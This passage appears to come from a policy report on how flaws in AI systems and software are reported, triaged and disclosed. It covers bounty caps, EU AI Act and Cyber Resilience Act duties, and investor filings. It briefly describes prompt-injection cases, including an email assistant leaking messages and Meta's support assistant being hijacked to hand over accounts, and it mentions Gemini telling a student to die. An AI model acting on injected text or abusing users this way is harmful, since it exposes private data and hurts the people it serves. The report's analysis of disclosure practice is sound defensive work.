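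The provider also needs to test how a repair affects ordinary use. If the assistant's 200,000 users each receive 20 emails a day, a new filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless emails would block 4,000 of them daily. The earlier estimate of 200 attacks a year is less than one a day, so nearly everything the filter blocked would be harmless. If some of those emails were about hospital appointments, the repair could do more harm than the leak.

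### Coping with too many reports

All this work takes time, and AI tools let people produce reports far faster than companies can check them. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd quadrupled within weeks, and most were irrelevant, according to Srugim's Hebrew-language article *בעקבות עלייה במספר הדיווחים*. The software project curl suspended its bounty, and Nextcloud took a similar step. Most of these reports are about ordinary software, but people can use the same tools to write weak reports about chatbots.

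Apple limits how many reports each researcher can have open and imposes a 30-day cooling-off period. This cap kept out a report of a serious macOS flaw found by the startup Bynario. Bynario's chief executive estimates the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, The Decoder notes. The startup had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks but had sent Apple only eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 before it hit the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Researchers can ask Apple for a higher limit, but this helps only if Apple reads the request quickly.

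Caps are easy to run, but they treat a valuable report and an invented one alike. The main alternatives have different weaknesses.

**Fees** make careless reports expensive. Suppose a company takes a $50 deposit with each report and, if the report is valid, returns the deposit and pays $500. Someone who sends 1,000 unchecked reports, ten of them valid, would earn $5,000 but lose $49,500 in deposits. A careful researcher with eight valid reports out of ten would earn $4,000 and lose $100. But someone who discovers that a chatbot has leaked her medical history should not have to pay to report it. The company would also profit from rejecting reports, so an outside body should hold the deposits.

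Reputation systems let people with a good record send more reports. According to Srugim, Apple can suspend researchers for up to six months, or ban them permanently, if they repeatedly submit unchecked AI findings. A record is a fair basis for choosing whose reports to read first, but many people harmed by AI will only report one problem, so they need a way to report that does not depend on a record.

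**Automated checks** suit many AI flaws because a program can run the prompts attached to a report 20 times and record the answers. The program could still miss a flaw that rarely appears, so it should rank reports and leave people to close them. Reports on prompt injection also contain text designed to hijack a model, so any model a company uses to read reports should not be able to access other reports or reject any.

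Checking findings before submitting them can spare the recipient some of this work. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme for open-source software, security engineers review AI findings before the maintainers see them. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a UK government pilot that also filtered out low-confidence findings, which kept human reviewers focused. A public reporting channel cannot rely on such checks because, unlike these programmes, it does not control what is sent.

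For a public channel, the best combination is probably automatic testing for everyone, generous limits for people with a good record, and a person who reads any report of severe harm, whoever sent it. The company should also check a random sample of the reports it closed, because otherwise it won't know how many good ones it rejected.

The UK's advice on disclosure programmes for AI safeguards is to prepare before inviting outsiders at all. AISI worked on it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and announced it as *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, it recommends that developers:

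- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success
- review the system and deal with the weaknesses they find before the programme opens
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for sharing a conversation

Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* explains that developers should also have mature security management in place before inviting reports, or they may mishandle them. This is good advice for controlling volume, because outsiders will otherwise send hundreds of reports of known problems. But a company shouldn't use it as an excuse to postpone a reporting channel indefinitely, since it can accept reports by email long before it is ready to pay for them.

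The two agencies warn that sorting reports could be costly and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They do not answer some of the hardest questions, including how to judge severity without knowing where people will use the model, and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work against several models.

### OpenAI's plan for critical software flaws

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a five-stage process based on its work on the PHP flaws. It concerns critical flaws in ordinary, widely used software and does not cover flaws in AI models. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

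1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a repair, and use advanced AI models to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice so that they can prepare.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the repair comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

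Maintainers decide which organisations to tell early by considering how many others each one protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only the details it needs.

The PHP response took two months and involved several companies and governments. OpenAI expects similar discoveries to increase sharply, so this process can't be used for every report. It suits the few flaws that affect a great many people, after someone has sorted them from the rest. But an AI developer could carry out stage one's search for related flaws for any serious report, since it needs little outside help.

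Early notice also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw, the risk is about 5% with five organisations and about 39% with 50. With PHP, the CVE numbers began circulating the day before the repair was released, and a research company accidentally published a video of its attack. Advice given to a few infrastructure providers may also have leaked. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that tools named after the flaw were scanning websites more than nine hours before the release, though about a third of the traffic from such tools was self-labelled as defensive.

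Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded attempts to exploit the flaws even earlier, four days before the release. Nobody knows whether those attackers learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently. An AI developer that shares a transferable jailbreak with ten competitors faces the same risk, so it should have a filter and a public warning ready before it tells them.

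### Telling many people at once

Once a repair or warning exists, the people who run affected systems have to hear about it and act. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, reviewed 15 campaigns, five that reported new flaws and ten that told people about known ones. None of the ten concerned AI, but they are useful evidence about how people respond:

| Who received the warning | Channel | Share fixed |
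|---|---|---|
| Network operators exposed to Heartbleed (2014) | Email | 57% |
| Customers of an internet provider (2019) | Quarantine by the provider | 86.6% |
| The same provider's customers | Email only | 75.1% |
| Owners of websites with a faulty privacy setting (2021) | Letter | 76.3% |
| The same kind of owners | Email | 33.9% |
| Operators of servers for connected devices (2024) | Email | 2.25% |

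Apart from those for Heartbleed and the internet provider's customers, the email campaigns achieved repair rates of about 2% to 34%. The Heartbleed figure makes email look more effective than it was, because the emails went out three weeks after huge publicity and the researchers had excluded devices whose owners probably couldn't repair them. Comparisons within one campaign are more reliable than those between campaigns, because the flaws and recipients differed. Letters achieved much higher repair rates than emails, but finding postal addresses took a lot of manual work.

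Finding the right person was the main obstacle in most of the campaigns. Public registers of website owners are often out of date, spam filters block unfamiliar senders, and many people ignore the messages that do arrive. One campaign sent 103,819 emails about 20,602 websites, and owners fixed only 17% or 24% of the sites, depending on the flaw.

The messages that worked best were short and in plain text, because logos and formatting made messages look like fraud. They came from a recognisable organisation, named the affected system and linked to a page with more information. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos also advise leaving out some details in case the message reaches the wrong person. They recommend that researchers use trusted intermediaries rather than mass email. One such intermediary is the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. The repair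 rate for the campaign that tried this approach was not yet available.

An AI provider has an advantage because it already has a relationship with its customers. It could show a warning inside the email assistant and keep forwarding off until the user has read it, much as the internet provider used quarantine.

Even a famous warning may not make people act. When the PHP repair came out, governments around the world urged everyone to install it, and Japan's prime minister asked people to act that night, as DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports. Some European government sites went offline as a precaution, which left people without services. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that still needed the update the next day:

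| Who installs updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company, on five selected networks | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Each server's owner, on four cloud networks | 12.5% | 22.7% |

IPinfo sells internet data and chose the networks itself, and some owners may have installed a repair that did not change the visible version number. Still, these factors do not easily explain so large a gap. If the email assistant's 200,000 users responded like the cloud owners, about 155,000 would still be exposed two weeks after a warning to switch it off. The provider should therefore change the setting for everyone and use the warning to explain the change.

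### Warning people who never used the system

A message inside the assistant can't reach the patients, relatives and journalists' sources whose emails leaked. The campaigns that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos reviewed offer little guidance on reaching such people, because they mostly addressed operators of the affected systems.

The provider can start with its logs. If the logs record which messages the assistant forwarded, the provider can find the senders' addresses and write to them directly. It should involve as few staff as possible, since investigating the leak means looking at private messages again. A warning that says "your message to this journalist has leaked" could expose a source whose employer reads her mail. A safer message would say that a security problem may have affected some correspondence and offer a private way to learn more.

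Sometimes the user is better placed than the provider to warn the people affected. A doctor, for example, knows which patients would be in danger if their test results leaked and how to reach them safely. But the provider can't assume that every user will pass the warning on, so it should ask for confirmation and offer to contact people itself.

If the logs are incomplete, the provider may have to warn the public. Organisations that already work with the people at risk, such as domestic abuse charities and press freedom groups, can help. The provider could also run a page where people enter an email address to find out whether it appears in the leaked messages. The provider should send the answer only to that address, or an abusive former partner could use the page to learn whom someone has been writing to.

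In the earlier example of the biased recruitment model, the employers have the applicants' contact details, but the vendor may not. Nobody can tell which women missed the shortlist because of the bias, so the employers would have to write to all 850 who missed it and offer each a new assessment by a person. If the letter only announced the bias, the women would learn that they might have missed out on a job but would have no way to act on it.

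The company won't be able to warn everyone affected individually. A forwarded email may mention a neighbour's illness without giving the neighbour's full name, and a camera that misclassifies passers-by may keep no record of who they were. The company has to reduce the harm to these people without their help, for example by asking whoever received the email to delete it, or by reversing decisions that relied on the camera.

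## Reports required by law and the risks they leave out

The researcher who found the biased recruitment model reported it voluntarily, but the vendor may be legally required to report it. The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use and requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Vendors have no such duty for most of the other flaws described so far. Some laws require a report only after somebody has been harmed, and others only after attackers have exploited a vulnerability. Many of these reports go to officials and never reach the public.

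| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | Within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of networked products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency; affected users | First notice within 24 hours |
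| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers | Incidents, plus a published safety framework | Set by each state | Set by each state |
| US securities law | Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Risks that matter to investors | The public | In annual and quarterly filings |

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

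- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four describe harm that has already happened. If a finder reports a dangerous flaw before it hurts anyone, the provider has no duty under Article 73 to tell an authority.

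Suppose the vendor learns on 1 March that its model has been ranking women too low, in breach of discrimination law. It must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the model caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days at most, by 16 March. The 15 days can also start when the employer becomes aware of the incident, so the vendor may lose time if the employer is slow to tell it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several member states. A vendor that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

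The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date of the incident, the time the company detected it and the date it realised it had to report. An authority can compare them to see how long the company waited.

The vendor then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before it changes the system in a way that could hide the cause. It can therefore suspend the rankings on the first day, but it should keep a copy of the old model and tell the authority before retraining it.

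The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The AI Office receives it instead if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include some systems used by police and banks. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

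Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the women who missed the shortlist. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists public trust among the aims of the reporting duty, along with detecting risks early and holding companies accountable. But the public can't judge how well a company handled an incident if only officials know about it.

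The duty also depends on what the system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, emotion recognition and several kinds of police work, but not general conversation. A companion chatbot that encourages people with eating disorders to skip meals would therefore normally fall outside Article 73, even if a user died. So would a driver-assistance system that fails to stop for people in the road, because the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle laws. Financial companies already report technical incidents under other rules. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they therefore need to report under the AI Act only when fundamental rights are involved, as with discriminatory loan decisions.

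Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have reporting duties under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't cover these duties. A company that makes both such a model and a recruitment tool built on it should check its obligations under each article, since a report under one may not satisfy the other.

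### A disputed starting date

It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The original date for recruitment was 2 August 2026.

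The amendment postpones only three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. According to the official explanation on EUR-Lex, standards and national authorities were not ready for the obligations in those three sections. The explanation doesn't mention incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Article 73 as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

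The opposing argument is that the postponed sections include the rules that make a system "high-risk", so until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody has anything to report. The Omnibus offers some support for this view. It moves machinery to a separate law, which must include an equivalent of Article 73 by August 2028, and one stated reason for that date is to align with the start of the high-risk rules. This doesn't settle the matter, and a provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date, because failing to file a required report is much worse than filing an unnecessary one.

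A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A vendor might therefore hesitate to retrain a biased model if retraining would bring the tool under the full set of rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

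### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all hardware and software that connects to a network, whether or not it contains AI. Its reporting rules took effect in September 2026. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) explains that a maker must report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Reports go to a national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker has 24 hours to send a first warning, 72 hours to add to it and two weeks to deliver a final report. The regulation specifies when the two weeks begin.

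Good-faith research doesn't count as exploitation, so the provider doesn't have to report anything when the researcher makes the email assistant forward invented messages between two test accounts. But if the law covers the product, the provider must report within 24 hours of finding evidence that a criminal has used the same attack on a customer. Ruohonen and Timmers note that the law excludes cloud computing, medical devices and motor vehicles. An assistant that runs entirely on the provider's servers may therefore fall outside the law, while one built into an email program on the user's computer is more likely to be covered.

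The law also requires either the maker or the response team to inform affected users and possibly the general public. This is a clear advantage over Article 73. But a warning to users wouldn't necessarily reach the patients and journalists' sources whose messages were in the users' inboxes.

The weakest part of the duty is the phrase "reliable evidence". Ruohonen and Timmers ask whose evidence counts, and warn that makers may report too little if they alone decide. A maker that keeps few logs will rarely have evidence of an attack. Authorities can run their own checks, and may later find that a maker broke the law by staying silent. But a maker that discovers a vulnerability before attackers do can still fix it without telling anyone.

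Two other requirements apply before any attack. Makers must have a coordinated disclosure policy, and they should sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The second is hard to apply to AI assistants because prompt injection is a known weakness that no developer can completely remove. Authorities that interpret this requirement strictly could object to almost any assistant that reads text from outsiders. It would be more workable for them to check whether the maker has limited what an attacker could gain.

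Anyone may voluntarily report vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses to a response team. An independent finder whose report a company has ignored can do this even if the company has no duty to report.

### Frontier laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for large developers of the most advanced models. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, such laws require developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. New York's law applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not cover a small vendor that rents a model for its recruitment tool.

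All three laws use California's very high threshold for a catastrophe, which counts deaths, serious injuries and damage. One risk they cover is a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it. The threshold determines which risks a developer must plan for, but it may not determine which incidents they must report. Developers should check each statute for what counts as a reportable incident, who receives the report and when it is due.

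The safety framework is public, so outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises. But the framework describes how the company plans to handle catastrophic risks, so it might not mention that the company's chatbot leaks users' conversations. The laws also don't protect outside researchers who might discover the leak.

### Five cases compared

The email assistant in this comparison runs partly on the user's computer, and all five products are sold in the EU:

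| Case | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds the email leak, and nobody has exploited it | No report | Voluntary report only |
| Criminals use the email leak | No report, because email is not a high-risk use | Report within 24 hours |
| A recruitment model ranks women too low | Report within 15 days, once the duty applies | No report, because there is no attacker |
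| A companion chatbot gives dangerous diet advice | No report | No report |
| A car fails to stop for people in the road | No report under this Act | No report |

Other laws may fill some of these gaps. For example, data protection law has rules for leaks of personal data, and vehicle regulators investigate crashes. But neither of these two laws would require anyone to report the chatbot, even though it may be hurting people every day.

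The first case is also the one in which a report could do the most good, since nobody has been hurt yet. But if a law required companies to report every such flaw, authorities would receive thousands of reports about flaws that nobody had repaired, and a break-in at one agency could reveal them all. Fear of such leaks caused a dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act, which negotiators resolved by letting national response teams delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances. Voluntary coordinated disclosure therefore remains the main route for reporting flaws that have not yet caused harm.

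### Comparing incidents with investor filings

Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Companies can face legal action for false statements or half-truths, so they have reason to word the filings carefully. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

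Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these warnings covered the harm that AI systems later caused. They started with 9,001 AI incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of them. Only 2,230 incidents involved an SEC-registered company. They excluded 329 of these that didn't have suitable filings from both before and after the incident, leaving 1,901.

The comparison had three steps:

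1. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident to one of the 24 subdomains in MIT's risk taxonomy.
2. The same model looked for passages about AI in the filings' risk sections and assigned those that described an AI risk to the same subdomains. It found 2,367 such passages.
3. The researchers checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing or reported the incident itself.

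For example, Alphabet's filings before and after November 2024 disclosed the type of risk behind the message in which Gemini told a student to die. Neither filing disclosed the type of risk behind the search changes that cut traffic to Turkish news outlets in the same month. These are the totals for all 1,901 incidents:

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
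| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

The labels seem reasonably reliable. A human coder labelled 100 filing passages without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched closely (kappa of 0.89). Two coders also checked 94 incidents that the method had matched to a warning, and found that the warning described the harm in 89.

Half of the incidents had no matching warning. That share falls to 42% with broader risk categories, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. A stricter comparison would have found fewer matches, because almost half of the valid ones relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

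A match shows that a company described a type of risk, not that it disclosed a flaw. In January 2026, Meta's annual report warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Three months later, hackers got Meta's support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts. The warning covered this kind of attack, but account holders could not have learned from it that the assistant was unsafe. A company that repaired every reported flaw within a day could still appear in the "not disclosed" column, and one that ignored every report could appear in the first column. The study therefore measures how companies describe risks to the public, not how well they coordinate disclosure with finders.

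### Which harms the filings left out

The filings disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, which include errors, false answers and successful attacks. They did so for four of the 169 incidents (2%) involving social system harms, which are damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation or surveillance, and concentration of power.

Companies that list many risks will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, an earlier filing would have disclosed the risk behind 29% of the social system harms, but the real figure was 1%. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Microsoft had previously disclosed the risk behind 60% of its system failures but none of its social system harms.

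The overall figure of one half hides a large change over time:

| Incidents | Never disclosed, earlier period | Never disclosed, later period |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that affect groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |
| All matched incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |

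This improvement may not mean that products are safer, since a company could get a perfect score by listing all 24 types of risk in every filing. Something similar seems to have happened with cybersecurity. Earlier research found a link between companies' warnings and later breaches, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began disclosing the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

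Filings also changed little after an incident. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general changes in another 44%. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type appeared in a filing before or after the event, the filing mentioned only the harm to the company.

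The 1,901 matched incidents are a skewed sample of AI harm. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the matched incidents, partly because the records often don't name the company whose system the criminals used. The sample also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the percentages mostly reflect a few very large businesses.

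### Financial and double materiality

The SEC's standard is a form of financial materiality, under which companies disclose what could affect investors. Under impact materiality, companies disclose how their activities could harm other people, even if the companies themselves never lose money. Requiring both is called double materiality.

Supporters of financial materiality argue that serious harm eventually costs a company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so filings for investors should already cover it. They can also argue that securities law should protect investors and leave protecting the public to AI regulation. A long list of harms with no financial effect could make filings less useful to investors.

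The first argument works much better for some harms than for others. An applicant who can show discrimination may be able to sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when false stories spread through a search engine and damage public debate. This fits the findings, since companies disclosed the risks of discrimination and privacy loss far more often than those of social system harms. But Allmendinger and colleagues could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. Some companies may have omitted risks that did threaten their finances.

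Financial materiality also depends on the size of the company. A harm that costs $4 million is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 million, but 0.001% for one that earns $400 billion. The victims lose as much in both cases, but only the smaller company is likely to consider the loss material. This may explain why Amazon had previously disclosed the relevant risk for only eight of its 150 incidents.

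Supporters of double materiality argue that public disclosure can push companies to reduce harm they could otherwise ignore. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups after an outside audit published them. Both cases involved specific records of what had gone wrong, so they are better evidence for publishing incidents than for adding general warnings to annual reports. One proposal would have companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they already use to announce important events between regular filings.

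Double materiality would not automatically lead companies to report the missing risks either. European sustainability standards already use it, but none of their ten topics is specifically about AI. Companies that follow these standards are also less likely to treat harm to communities as material than harm to workers or customers, which resembles the pattern in the SEC filings.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could instead make such harms expensive. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and the EU can fine very large online platforms up to 6% of turnover. A credible threat of a fine that large would matter to investors, so the risk would belong in a company's filings even under the present standard. Past incidents also suggest that such pressure changes products. Meta shut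 down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

But an authority can fine only companies that have broken a law. Discrimination in hiring is illegal in many countries, while a change to a search algorithm that halves a newspaper's traffic may be legal. Competition authorities can act against some concentrations of power. AI safety institutes have the expertise to test advanced models, but they cannot fine anyone.
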